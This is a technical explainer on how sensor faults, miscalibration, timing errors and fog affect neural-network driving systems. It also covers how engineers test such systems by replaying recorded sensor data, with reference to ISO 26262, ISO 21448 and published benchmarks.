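# Sensor failures in neural-network driving systems and testing with recorded sensor data

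## What a driving network receives and how a recording tests it

A driving network is a neural network that turns data from a vehicle's sensors into a list of detected objects, a planned path, or steering and braking commands. Driver-assistance functions and driverless cars both use such networks. The sensor data can be poor because dirt settles on a lens, a cable drops data, or fog scatters laser light. The car may also turn into a street unlike anything in the network's training data.

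Engineers want to know how a network reacts to these conditions before it drives on public roads. Waiting for suitable fog is slow, and the fog differs each time. So they record sensor data, alter it where needed, and run each version of the software on the same data. The concern here is unintended failure. Deliberate attacks on sensors are a separate problem with their own standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

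### Pixels, points and speeds

Most automated vehicles combine cameras with sensors that measure distance, though the equipment varies. For example, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a widely used set of driving data, comes from two cars that drove through Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras, one lidar and five radars.

A camera delivers a grid of pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. The six nuScenes cameras each took images of 1600 by 900 pixels twelve times a second, or roughly 100 million pixels a second in total. The images capture colour, edges and lettering but not distance, so a network has to infer distance from the picture and makes large errors.

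A lidar sends out laser light and times the echo. Each echo becomes a point with a position in space and an intensity, or how strongly the surface reflected the light. The nuScenes lidar swept a full circle 20 times a second with 32 beams and delivered up to 1.4 million points a second, accurate to about 2 cm, over a nominal range of 70 m. The points thin out quickly with distance. A labelled object could contain 12,000 points at 3 m but at most about 100 at 80 m.

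A radar does the same with radio waves. It also uses the Doppler shift of the echo to measure how fast an object approaches or recedes. The nuScenes radars reached 250 m and measured speed to within 0.1 km/h, but they returned few points, at most 40 on an object at 10 m and 10 at 50 m. They also place an object less precisely than a lidar does.

Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes the same sensor roles in current systems, with radar still measuring range and speed in bad weather. Because the sensors fail under different conditions, developers usually combine their data into one estimate of the surroundings, which is called sensor fusion. Fusion can compensate for a weak sensor, but it also allows bad data from one sensor to enter the combined estimate.

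### From sensor to steering

Picture a car at 40 km/h at dusk. A pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 m ahead.

A modular system runs separate pieces of software in sequence, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual order. A perception module finds and classifies the objects in the sensor data and estimates their positions and motion. Here it might output "pedestrian, 30 m ahead, 2 m to the right, walking left at 1.4 m/s". A prediction module forecasts her path over the next few seconds and predicts that she will be in the car's lane in about a second and a half. A planning module computes a trajectory that slows the car, and a control module converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

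Neural networks can serve as several of these modules, most commonly perception. The weak point is where one module passes its output to the next. If perception misses a pedestrian, prediction doesn't forecast her path and the planner keeps the car at speed, even though both modules work correctly. Kapse lists this propagation of errors among the main drawbacks of modular designs. He also notes that perception often passes on only a box and a class label, which drops context the planner could have used, such as that a pedestrian is looking at her phone.

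*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a system end-to-end when its developers optimise the mapping from inputs to outputs as one learned whole, with a driving action or a planned path as the final objective. The idea goes back to 1989 and a system called ALVINN. Kapse describes it as feeding a camera image of 30 by 32 cells and a laser range image of 8 by 32 cells through 29 hidden units to an output that set how sharply to turn. Current systems look very different, and many compute a map of the lanes or a set of detected objects as an intermediate step. Unlike in a modular system, training shapes these intermediate results to serve the final plan.

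When a modular car fails to slow down for a pedestrian, an engineer can open the object list and find the pedestrian missing. A pure sensor-to-steering network has no such list, so the engineer can see only that the car did not slow down. Guan and colleagues warn that this can make a unified model harder to debug. They argue that the useful decision is which intermediate outputs to keep visible, regardless of what the architecture is called.

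### Three reasons for missing a pedestrian

Suppose the car does fail to register her. The cause matters, because the repair differs.

It may be a **sensor fault**, a defect in a sensor or in its mounting, calibration, timing or data link. Perhaps the camera's link stalled and kept delivering an image from half a second earlier, when the kerb was empty. Even a better network could not have detected her from that image, because she wasn't in it.

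Even when every sensor works, the scene may differ from the data the network learned from. This is called a **distribution shift**. In the nuScenes data, for example, only 11.6% of the labelled moments are at night, and the weather that Caesar and colleagues list is sun, rain and clouds. Snow would therefore be a distribution shift for a network trained only on these data.

The network can also misread a clear image of a kind it has processed thousands of times. These **ordinary errors** never fall to zero, so an example test in *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, a guide from the automotive test standards body ASAM, sets its pass mark as a percentage of objects detected. A tester has to know the ordinary error rate before blaming misses on fog or a broken camera, since some of the misses in fog would have happened in sunshine too.

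Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) each cover part of this subject. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of that standard, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. A fault can show up as an error, which is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. The error can lead to a failure, where the component stops doing what its designers intended. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, adds that a fault can be permanent, transient or intermittent. A connector that loses contact on rough roads and recovers on smooth ones would have an intermittent fault, which is hard to reproduce.

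ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe as long as it works as intended. That is a large assumption for a driving network, which can be unsafe when it first encounters snow without malfunctioning, because it is still computing exactly what its trained parameters determine. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality", and its introduction says that the concern applies particularly to functions that use machine learning. The hazards come from insufficiencies of performance or specification. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a short sensor range or a classifier that confuses two kinds of object. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers asked for, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody listed.

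Sensor faults therefore belong mainly to ISO 26262, and harmful distribution shifts to ISO 21448, which also covers ordinary errors that contribute to a hazard. The two standards overlap, and ISO's own overview assigns the effects of weather and electromagnetic interference to both. If vibration blurs an image because the designers put the camera in a poor place, ISO 21448 treats the problem as a design matter, while a short circuit in the same camera is a fault under ISO 26262. Newer documents in this area include ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and a UN regulation on automated driving.

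People who test these systems often use two terms from ISO 21448. An **insufficiency** is a weakness already present in the system, and a **triggering condition** is a condition in a scene that sets off the insufficiency and so leads to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the poor classification, and the triggering condition is the set of circumstances that cause the confusion. At dusk, the triggering condition might be a dark coat against a dark hedge, and the insufficiency might be the detector's weakness at low contrast. A triggering condition need not be a distribution shift, since the training data may contain plenty of dark coats. Many shifts are also harmless, as when a network meets an unfamiliar style of house front and drives on correctly.

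The **operational design domain** (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the developers designed the system. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) lists restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, along with required road or traffic features. An ODD might be motorways at up to 130 km/h, day and night, without snow. The developer states the ODD, but the training data may not cover all of it. If the ODD includes dusk and the training data contain very little of it, the network can encounter a distribution shift while the car is still within its ODD.

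### Why reading the code does not help

To check conventional software, ISO 26262 relies partly on people reading the code. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of how to verify machine learning in cars, cites two practices from the standard's software part, inspecting the implementation and measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have executed. It concludes that certain requirements of this type cannot apply to machine-learned components.

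When a programmer writes a braking rule by hand, the code contains a line such as "if the gap is shorter than the stopping distance, brake". A reviewer can check the condition, and a coverage tool can report whether any test reached that line. The program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers. The same code can run a network that detects pedestrians well or one that doesn't detect them at all, because the behaviour depends on parameters set by training, often many millions of them. No single parameter represents "pedestrian". Processing one photograph of an empty car park can run nearly every line of the program, so a coverage tool will report close to full coverage even though the test hasn't shown whether the network can detect a pedestrian.

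The remaining option is to feed the network inputs and examine its outputs, so choosing and controlling those inputs is central to the work.

### One clip, two versions

A clip of the dusk scene in the nuScenes format lasts 20 seconds and holds 1,440 camera images, 400 lidar sweeps and 1,300 radar scans, all with timestamps. It becomes a **test recording** once it is stored under a version number, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

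To score a network on this clip, a tester needs **ground truth**, the reference description of what was in the scene. For nuScenes, human annotators labelled two moments per second, 40 in all, and drew a box around each object with its position, size, heading and class. Caesar and colleagues count a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the centre of the labelled box, and they average the results over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. A detection that places the pedestrian 0.7 m from her labelled position is correct at every limit except 0.5 m.

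Ground truth labels are made by people and can omit objects. The nuScenes annotators labelled objects that at least one lidar or radar point had touched, so a distant person visible only in the camera image could go without a box. A network that correctly detected that person would then be charged with a false alarm. Planned paths are harder to score because more than one can be safe. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), a set of 4,021 recorded segments of rare situations, therefore supplements the route driven with human raters' preferences among possible paths.

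Suppose a team runs the clip through versions 7 and 8 of a network. The pedestrian steps off the kerb at second 9. Version 7 first detects her at second 9.5 and version 8 at second 11. A car at 40 km/h travels almost 17 m in the time between the two detections. If the team had tested the versions on the road on two successive evenings, the light, the pedestrian's coat and the traffic would all have changed, and the team could not have identified the cause of the delay. When the data are identical and the replay delivers them identically, the only remaining explanation is the change in software.

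Version 8 may well be the better network on average. That is what makes a **regression**, a case that the older version handled correctly and the newer one does not, so easy to overlook. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, calls such cases negative flips and measures their share of all test inputs:

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right)$$

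Here $N$ is the number of inputs, $y_i$ is the ground truth for input $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the output of the old or the new version. The term after the sum equals 1 when the new version is wrong and the old one was right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose version 7 passes 900 of 1,000 clips and version 8 passes 920. The gain of 20 could consist of 50 repaired clips and 30 broken ones, a negative flip rate of 3%. Finding the 30 requires running both versions on the same clips and comparing the results clip by clip, because the totals give only the net change.

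*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips, where a new model misclassifies an input that the old one got right, can affect even inputs that the old model classified with high confidence. It also reports that these flips are most likely when developers add new classes. Both papers study image classification, which is simpler than driving, but a team that adds an e-scooter class to its detector has reason to rerun its pedestrian clips.

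The test described so far is **open loop**, which means the network's output does not change its later input. ASAM defines data replay this way, as feeding recorded data to the system under test and comparing its responses with a reference. In the dusk clip, the human driver braked at second 10, so the recorded car slows down whatever version 8 does. The clip cannot show whether version 8 would have stopped in time.

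In a **closed loop**, the system's actions move the vehicle, in a simulator or on a track, and so change what the sensors pick up next. If version 8 brakes late, the pedestrian appears larger in the next image. This is closer to real driving, but it makes versions harder to compare, because versions 7 and 8 no longer receive the same input once they brake differently. Guan and colleagues explain that a closed-loop test scores the network in situations it brought about itself, whereas an open-loop test uses situations that the recorded driver got into.

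## Faults in sensors, calibration and timing

A fault such as a cracked lens or a loose bracket affects a driving network only by changing the data the network receives. For each fault, it is therefore useful to know how the data change and whether the sensor can report the fault.

Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber (2020), in *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors*, sort the faults of cameras, lidars and radars into seven classes: defective internal parts, damage to the sensor's cover, a layer of dirt or ice on it, mounting problems, security attacks, bad environmental conditions, and crosstalk from other sensors. They put only defective parts under ISO 26262 and the other six classes under the forerunner of ISO 21448, which covers performance limits. A bracket that has slipped by one degree therefore falls under the standard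 for performance limits, although it is a mechanical fault.

### Cameras

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, examined a vehicle's front camera part by part and listed 26 failure modes with their effects on the image. Two of them, a failed image processor and water in the camera, always leave the vehicle without an image. Nineteen always produce an altered image, and five, such as electrical overload, can do either. These figures count kinds of failure, and some kinds may well occur far more often on the road than others.

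A **dead camera** is easy to detect. At the nuScenes rate of twelve images a second, the receiving computer can notice within about 80 milliseconds that images have stopped arriving. **Lost frames** are the same fault in short bursts, and the receiver can count the missing images if each one carries a running number. In *MSC-Bench*, a set of altered nuScenes data, Hao, Liu and colleagues imitate a dead camera by removing two, four or five of the six views, and lost frames by dropping up to five images in six. They chose these levels for the benchmark rather than deriving them from failure rates in cars.

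A **frozen camera**, like the one with the stalled link in the dusk scene, keeps sending its last good image. Ceccarelli and Secci mention that the image can also freeze when the step that corrects lens distortion fails. The repeated image is sharp and correctly exposed, so the fault isn't visible in any single image. Comparing two images can reveal it, because sensor noise means that even a parked camera hardly ever delivers exactly the same pixel values twice. The freeze does more harm if the software stamps each image with its arrival time, because the old image then gets a new timestamp and the next module treats it as current.

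**Wrong exposure** comes from a shutter or iris that no longer admits the right amount of light. Software can easily detect an entirely black or white image, though it can hardly recover the scene from it. Less extreme errors are harder to detect, because an underexposed image at noon looks much like a correct image at dusk, and the camera may have no independent measure of the street's brightness.

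Gravel thrown up by other vehicles can scratch or crack the lens, which adds a line or a more complicated pattern to every image. Condensation adds halos. Dust can also settle inside the camera, where washers can't reach it. Marks on the lens stay in the same place in the image while the scenery moves, so software can find them by comparing many images. They are much harder to identify in a single image, where a dark streak could be a scratch or a cable over the road. Ceccarelli and Secci also list a rare fault in which a lidar's laser damages the camera's image sensor and leaves bright lines across the picture.

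### Dirt on the lens

The front camera usually sits behind the windscreen. *WoodScape* (2019), a paper on a set of fisheye images from surround-view cameras, notes that these cameras sit outside. They collect dirt and water thrown up from the road. The paper separates opaque soiling, typically mud and dust, from transparent soiling, typically water and ice, but adds that water often produces opaque patches too. Mud dries quickly and then hides the same part of every image, while water and foam move across the lens. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) calls the first kind of soiling static and the second dynamic.

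Dirt on a camera lens doesn't trigger an electronic error because every pixel still works, so a separate network has to detect it in the image. According to *SoilingNet* (2019), earlier driver-assistance systems used such a detector to warn the driver that the vision functions had become less reliable. In more automated cars, it can trigger a system that cleans the lens.

The soiling images that *SoilingNet* released as part of WoodScape were the first public set of their kind. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, examined the 5,000 public images from the original set of 76,448. Annotators had marked 39% of the pixels as clear, 12% as transparent, 19% as semi-transparent and 30% as opaque. The camera usually took seven or eight consecutive images of a scene, and the original division split these between the training and test folders.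 A detector could therefore be tested on nearly the same soiling it had been trained on.

The labels are also unreliable. Beránek and colleagues found 685 images with plainly wrong annotations, such as ones cut off partway, another 519 with ambiguous annotations, and about 1,375 where annotators had applied the classes inconsistently. After they split the images by scene, their best network reached 94.0% accuracy. But they cleaned only the training and validation images, so that figure measures agreement with test labels that probably contain the same kinds of error.

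*Let's Get Dirty* (2019) instead used a generative network to add artificial dirt to 10,000 clean WoodScape images. The objects in the clean originals were already labelled, so researchers can directly measure how much the dirt worsens a network's performance. Neither approach shows how often a lens gets dirty in normal use. People collected the real images because they were dirty, so the 30% share of opaque pixels can't be used to estimate how much dirt to expect in an ordinary winter.

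### Lidar

If one of the stacked beams of the nuScenes lidar fails, every sweep loses a ring of points. Near the car, the neighbouring beams cover the gap. Farther away they may not, because beams 1.3° apart are more than a metre apart at 50 m, and only one or two of them hit a standing adult. At that distance, one **missing beam** can halve the number of points on a pedestrian or remove them all.

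The sensor itself is well suited to reporting this kind of defect. Goelles and colleagues describe a patent for checking whether a lidar's spin rate, laser power, laser frequency and detector alignment are within tolerance, and a manufacturer's data protocol that includes errors and warnings. Little else is public, because manufacturers keep the internals of their products confidential.

**Reduced density** means fewer points everywhere, for instance because a film of dirt weakens the light in both directions, and the sweep resembles one from a cheaper lidar. A **blocked field of view** removes a whole sector, as mud on one side of the cover can do. This is dangerous because a lidar also receives no echo from open space, so a sector without points could be blocked or empty. The road surface helps to tell which, since it normally returns some points close to the car. A sector without even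 those is suspect.

**Incomplete echoes** leave gaps at particular objects. Dark or poorly reflecting surfaces return too little light, so a black car may have holes in it or be missing from an otherwise complete scan of the street. In *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, Park, Cho and colleagues (2023) tested a production-grade lidar on real roads and in simulated environments at Hyundai, and they list an object's reflectivity, sunlight and contamination of the cover among the factors that can degrade its performance. *Robo3D* (2023), a benchmark of corrupted lidar data, illustrates how a cloud of dust can also send back an echo before the light reaches the target. In each of these cases the lidar has measured correctly, so it has no malfunction to report.

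Research has covered these faults unevenly. Of the 95 publications on lidar faults that Goelles and colleagues reviewed, 46 dealt with environmental conditions, two with mounting and one with mechanical damage to the cover.

**Crosstalk** occurs when one lidar receives another's light, either directly or after it reflects off a surface. A pulse from the other sensor that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires looks like the echo of an object 15 m away. According to *Robo3D*, most of the resulting false points appear in the middle distance between the sensors.

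How much of this happens seems to depend heavily on the model and the mounting:

- *ShanghaiTech Mapping Robot is All You Need* (2024) ran many lidars together on one robot. Only two units of one model and one of another showed noisy points, which lay behind a wall or below the floor, and all of them still detected every valid object.
- In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, crosstalk was so bad for one lidar that the researchers excluded it after several attempts at shielding. Fog made matters worse, because it scattered one sensor's light into another.
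- Kim (2026), in *High-Altitude Structural Landmark Perception and Crosstalk Filtering Using Multiple LiDARs*, traces crosstalk on a test car to the overlap between the fields of view of its own roof-mounted lidars. The car needs the overlap for dense coverage of overhead signs.

*SSCATeR* (2025) tested networks that detect drones in lidar data, and attributed 20 of one network's 106 false detections and 33 of another's 332 to crosstalk. Direct crosstalk produced far more stray points than reflected crosstalk, but it caused only 12 of those 33 false detections, while reflected crosstalk caused 21. The paper's explanation is that direct light was much brighter than any drone's echo in the training data, whereas reflected light was about as bright as a drone's echo. If that is right, the harm depends more on how closely the bad data resemble a real object than on how much bad data there is.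 None of these four studies measured how often lidars on different cars interfere with each other in ordinary traffic.

### Radar

Most automotive radars send chirps, short signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter is sending at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. The receiver also picks up chirps from other radars in the same band. Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues (2026) distinguish two effects of this interference in *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar*. If the radars' chirps differ, the interference spreads out and raises the background noise, but if they are alike, it can produce a **ghost target**, an apparent object where there is none.

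*Radar Communication for Combating Mutual Interference of FMCW Radars* (2018) gives an example with two cars 70 m apart whose identical radars start their chirps at the same moment. The true echo travels 140 m out and back, but the other car's signal travels only 70 m, so the receiver computes half the true distance and outputs a ghost target at 35 m.

Such coincidences should be rare, because the other chirp has to fall within the narrow band that the receiver lets through. *Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation Using Adaptive Noise Canceller* (2019) estimates the chance by dividing the receiver's bandwidth by the chirp's, which gives 1.2% for two identical radars with a receiver bandwidth of 9 MHz and a chirp bandwidth of 750 MHz. The paper also cites other researchers' estimates of about 0.1% or less. These are all calculated figures that depend on the radar's settings, not rates per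 kilometre driven.

Raised noise is the more general problem, and it removes weak echoes first. *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (2019) names pedestrians and cyclists as the targets it may hide. Longman, Mardiks and colleagues measured the effect at General Motors with up to 30 interfering radars (*Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, 2026). Fifteen of them raised one radar's noise floor by 6.5 dB, a factor of about 4.5. Because an echo's power falls with the fourth power of distance, this cuts the maximum range by 31%. In a field test of another radar, the range fell from 200 m to 80 m. A target at 180 m began to fade with seven interferers and disappeared after twelve.

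Two radars in the same chamber failed in opposite ways when interference raised the noise level. One used a fixed detection threshold, so the noise crossed it and appeared as numerous false objects. The other raised its threshold along with the noise, which avoided these false objects but lost weaker detections. A network trained on data from one radar would be poorly prepared for the other's behaviour under interference, even if their data looked similar on a quiet road.

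A radar can, in principle, detect interference. Miccoli and colleagues simulate radars that count the corrupted chirps in each frame and switch frequency when there are too many. In their model, a frame is lost when a fifth of its chirps are corrupted, and the radar fails when it loses three frames in a row, which last about 77 milliseconds in a front radar. Longman and colleagues consider today's interference manageable because relatively few vehicles carry radar, but they expect that to change.

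A working radar can also produce ghosts without a second radar, when its signal bounces off a wall or guardrail on the way to or from an object. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2024) contains 111 hand-labelled recordings, totalling 71 minutes, with roughly 100,000 points from ghosts and 600,000 from real objects. Its makers chose scenes where such reflections occur and kept the car parked, so the ratio of one ghost point to six real ones does not represent normal driving. An earlier study on related data, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020), trained a network to label ghosts. The network found about 56% of the ghosts, and about 53% of the points or objects it labelled as ghosts were actually ghosts.

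### One degree of yaw

Combining sensors requires knowing where each one sits on the car and which way it points. Engineers measure this once, in a step called extrinsic calibration, and the software uses the stored values to convert every measurement into one common set of coordinates. If a sensor then turns in its mounting, its data remain flawless and all its objects appear in the wrong place. For a yaw error $\theta$, a rotation to the left or right, an object at distance $d$ shifts sideways by

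$$e = d \tan\theta$$

| Yaw error | Shift at 20 m | Shift at 50 m | Shift at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.17 m | 0.44 m | 0.87 m |
| 1° | 0.35 m | 0.87 m | 1.75 m |
| 2° | 0.70 m | 1.75 m | 3.49 m |

Suppose a camera has turned by 1° and the lidar has not. A fusion module compares their object lists and treats two detections less than 1 m apart as the same pedestrian. At 60 m the two positions are 1.05 m apart, so the module reports two pedestrians to the planner when there is only one. It merges the two detections once the pedestrian is closer than about 57 m, where the gap is less than 1 m.

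Many fusion networks combine the data earlier, before any objects have been detected. They project each lidar point into the camera image and attach the image data found there. In an image 1,600 pixels wide that covers 70°, a calibration error of 1° shifts the points by about 20 pixels near the centre. A pedestrian half a metre wide at 50 m is only about 11 pixels wide, so the lidar points on her body can be paired with the image of something beside her, such as a hedge.

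The same error can make a vehicle appear to be in the wrong lane. With lanes 3.5 m wide, a car in the middle of the next lane is 1.75 m from the line. If that car is 60 m away, a 2° error shifts its measured position by 2.1 m, into the path of the automated car, which may brake unnecessarily. An error in the other direction is worse, because a stopped car can appear to be outside the lane it is blocking. Hao and colleagues use rotations of 1°, 2° and 3° for their three levels of misalignment. The largest shifts the measured position of an object 50 m away by 2.6 m.

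Bumps and vibration are usually suspected of moving sensors out of position. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, report that the collection of ONCE, another driving dataset, needed recalibration almost every day. They don't give the number of degrees the sensors had moved, and this finding from a research fleet can't be applied to production cars with sturdier mountings. The review by Goelles and colleagues found no publication on lidars that had changed position.

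### A tenth of a second

Timing errors also move objects. If data are late by $\Delta t$ and the object's speed relative to the car is $v$, the position is out by

$$e = v\,\Delta t$$

A car moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) travels 2 m in 100 milliseconds. If its radar data arrive that late as it approaches a stopped lorry, the radar could place the back of the lorry at 42 m when the lidar places it at 40 m. With the earlier matching limit of 1 m, the fusion module again outputs two objects. For traffic crossing from the side, the position error is across the lanes. If the data are 200 milliseconds old, a car crossing at 10 m/s appears 2 m behind its true position and may seem to be outside a lane it has already entered.

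Some delay in sensor data is unavoidable, but it does little damage if the timestamp is correct, because the software can move a detected object's position forward along its estimated path. A wrong timestamp is more harmful. It can occur, for example, when two sensors' clocks drift apart or when the computer records the time the data arrived instead of the time the sensor captured it.

In a bend, a timing error looks like a calibration error. A car turning at 20° per second rotates by 2° in 100 milliseconds, so a timing error of that length shifts the apparent position of an object 50 m away sideways by about 1.75 m, as would a sensor misaligned by 2°. Unlike a misalignment, the timing error causes no such shift on a straight road, so engineers who find two sensors disagreeing only in bends should check the clocks before adjusting the mounts.

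A lidar records the points in a single sweep at different times. The nuScenes lidar takes 50 milliseconds for one turn, during which a car at 20 m/s travels a metre, so the first and last points are measured from different positions. Software corrects for this using the car's estimated motion, but Dong and colleagues note that the correction can introduce its own errors. *Robo3D* shows the skewed point cloud that results when a lidar moves during a sweep.

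### Faults that give no warning

When a camera fails completely, its data stop, so the system can detect when the failure began and slow down or continue on its other sensors. The network may still perform poorly without the camera, but the failure adds no false data to the system's estimate of its surroundings.

When a camera image freezes or a sensor's calibration slowly drifts, data still arrives in the right format and at the right rate. Checksums also pass, because they only detect data altered in transmission. A pedestrian who reaches the kerb after the image freezes does not appear in it, so the kerb looks empty. Unless another check catches the fault, sensor fusion gives the bad sensor as much weight as before.

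Drift is also hard to detect because it has no definite start. A camera that turns by 0.01° a day is out by 1° after 100 days, but the change between consecutive drives is too small to notice. Comparing sensors eventually exposes the disagreement, but if a camera and a lidar differ by 0.87 m at 50 m, either could have moved. Determining which one did requires a third sensor or a landmark whose position is known from a map. Even then, ordinary errors can mask a real difference, since a camera's distance estimates are poor even in good conditions.

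It would help to know which of these faults are common. Ceccarelli and Secci wanted to rate each camera failure by risk, which requires its probability as well as its severity, but gave up for lack of reference data. The benchmarks by Hao and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues don't show how common the faults are either, because they deliberately apply every fault to all the data. Such work gives a team a good list of possible faults, but the team has to find their frequencies in its own fleet's repair and diagnostic records.

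## Weather, light and scenes missing from training

Engineers can learn from repair records how often cameras break and brackets slip, but these records don't cover fog. Fog can make the network's input data much poorer even when every sensor passes its self-test, because it weakens light travelling from the object to the sensor. This loss follows fairly simple physics, so engineers can estimate it in advance.

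### Fog

Fog droplets scatter away part of the light travelling from an object to the camera. They also scatter daylight into the lens, which lays a grey veil over the picture. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a set of simulated driving scenes with calibrated fog, compute the brightness $I$ of each pixel as

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the object's brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $d$ is the distance. The extinction coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly the fog weakens light per metre.

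Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40 on a scale up to 255, the hedge just behind her 60, and the fog 200. At 30 m, with $\beta$ = 0.06 per metre, the coat comes out at 174 and the hedge at 177. The difference has shrunk from 20 to about 3, which camera noise can easily hide. The veil adds the same amount to both, so it drops out of the difference, and the contrast $C$ depends only on the clear-air contrast $C_0$ and the distance:

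$$C = C_0 e^{-\beta d}$$

Visibility $V$ is the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5% of its clear-air value. Solving for that distance gives

$$V = \frac{\ln 20}{\beta} \approx \frac{3}{\beta}$$

At a visibility of 50 m, $\beta$ is 0.06 per metre, so an object 30 m away keeps $e^{-1.8}$, or about 17%, of its contrast.

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, derive the power that comes back from a solid object at range $R$:

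$$P_{\text{fog}} = e^{-2\alpha R} P_{\text{clear}}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the equivalent of $\beta$ at the laser's wavelength. If the two are equal, the object at 30 m returns $e^{-3.6}$, or about 3%, of the light it would return in clear air. The table gives the results of both formulas for the three fog densities in FogDrive.

| Visibility | Camera contrast left at 30 m | Lidar return left at 30 m | Camera contrast left at 60 m | Lidar return left at 60 m |
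|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 58% | 34% | 34% | 12% |
| 100 m | 41% | 17% | 17% | 3% |
| 50 m | 17% | 3% | 3% | 0.07% |

Whether 3% is enough depends on the lidar and the object. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, put four lidars in a fog chamber in France. With visibility under 40 m, the lidars lost even a highly reflective target before it was 25 m away. Two of the lidars have a specified range of 120 m for a similar target in clear air.

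The formula predicts nearly the same limit. If the lidar needs the same minimum return in fog as in clear air, and the return also falls with the square of the distance, the calculated range at 40 m visibility is about 22 m. In clear air, these lidars detect a dark target that reflects 10% of the light up to 50 m away. At 50 m visibility, the same calculation reduces that range to about 17.5 m, so a dark coat 30 m away would be missing from the point cloud.

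These are old lidars, and newer ones are more sensitive. But more laser power adds little range in fog. Doubling it extends the range by 41% in clear air but by less than 6 m when visibility is 50 m, and Bijelic and colleagues note that lidars usually already operate at the limit set by eye-safety rules. On a wet road, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of half a second needs 23 m to stop from 50 km/h, so a range of 25 m is barely enough in town and far too short on a country road.

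Fog hardly affects radar because radar waves are much longer than fog droplets. Panwar and colleagues explain that a 77 GHz radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, while fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre.

### What the fog formulas leave out

The lidar formula covers only the light that returns from solid objects. Fog droplets also reflect some of the pulse, and this **backscatter** produces an echo from a few metres in front of the sensor. If a lidar reports only the strongest echo and the fog's echo is stronger than the object's, it outputs a point in mid-air and no point on the object. Hahner and colleagues calculate an example in which the fog's echo is stronger than that of a solid object 30 m away.

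Fog adds more false points where the view is open, because a wall or hillside at moderate range usually returns a stronger echo than the fog. In one of Hahner and colleagues' scenes, the false points form a half circle on the open side of the road and are absent on the side with a hill. An empty road ahead is also an open view, so fog can put false points where the planner needs free space.

Some lidars can report the last echo of each pulse as well as the strongest. This reduces the number of false points, but Hahner and colleagues still found many among the last echoes in real fog. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) found that thicker simulated fog shortened a lidar detector's range and caused it to report nonexistent vehicles and pedestrians near the car. Fog therefore causes both misses and false alarms, and a stricter threshold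 that removes the false alarms will also remove weak echoes from real objects.

The formulas also assume that fog is equally thick everywhere, but real fog comes in banks. They describe the fog with a single number, although droplet size matters too. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculates the attenuation and backscatter from the distribution of droplet sizes, using Mie's theory of how small spheres scatter light. In the French chamber, all the lidars did worse in fog with small droplets than in fog with large ones at the same visibility of about 13 m.

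Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ seems to be the smallest of these problems in thick fog. Bijelic and colleagues cite laboratory measurements in which fog and smoke weakened light equally at all wavelengths between 600 and 1500 nanometres when visibility was below 500 m. Those wavelengths include red light and the 905 nanometres used by the lidars they tested. However, the measurements were made in a very small chamber.

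### Rain and snow

Raindrops are much larger and farther apart than fog droplets, so moderate rain reduces the contrast of a camera image less than thick fog does. Water on the lens and the road usually causes more trouble than rain in the air. Drops on the lens bend the light and blur patches of the image, and at night a wet road reflects headlights and traffic lights, which hides the lane markings.

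*Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025), a work on laser sources that also discusses lidar, describes how raindrops and snowflakes appear as points in lidar data, with more points as the rain gets heavier. A wet road returns fewer points than a dry one because it reflects much of the beam forwards, away from the sensor. A check that uses missing road points to detect a blocked lidar may therefore mistake a wet road for mud on the cover.

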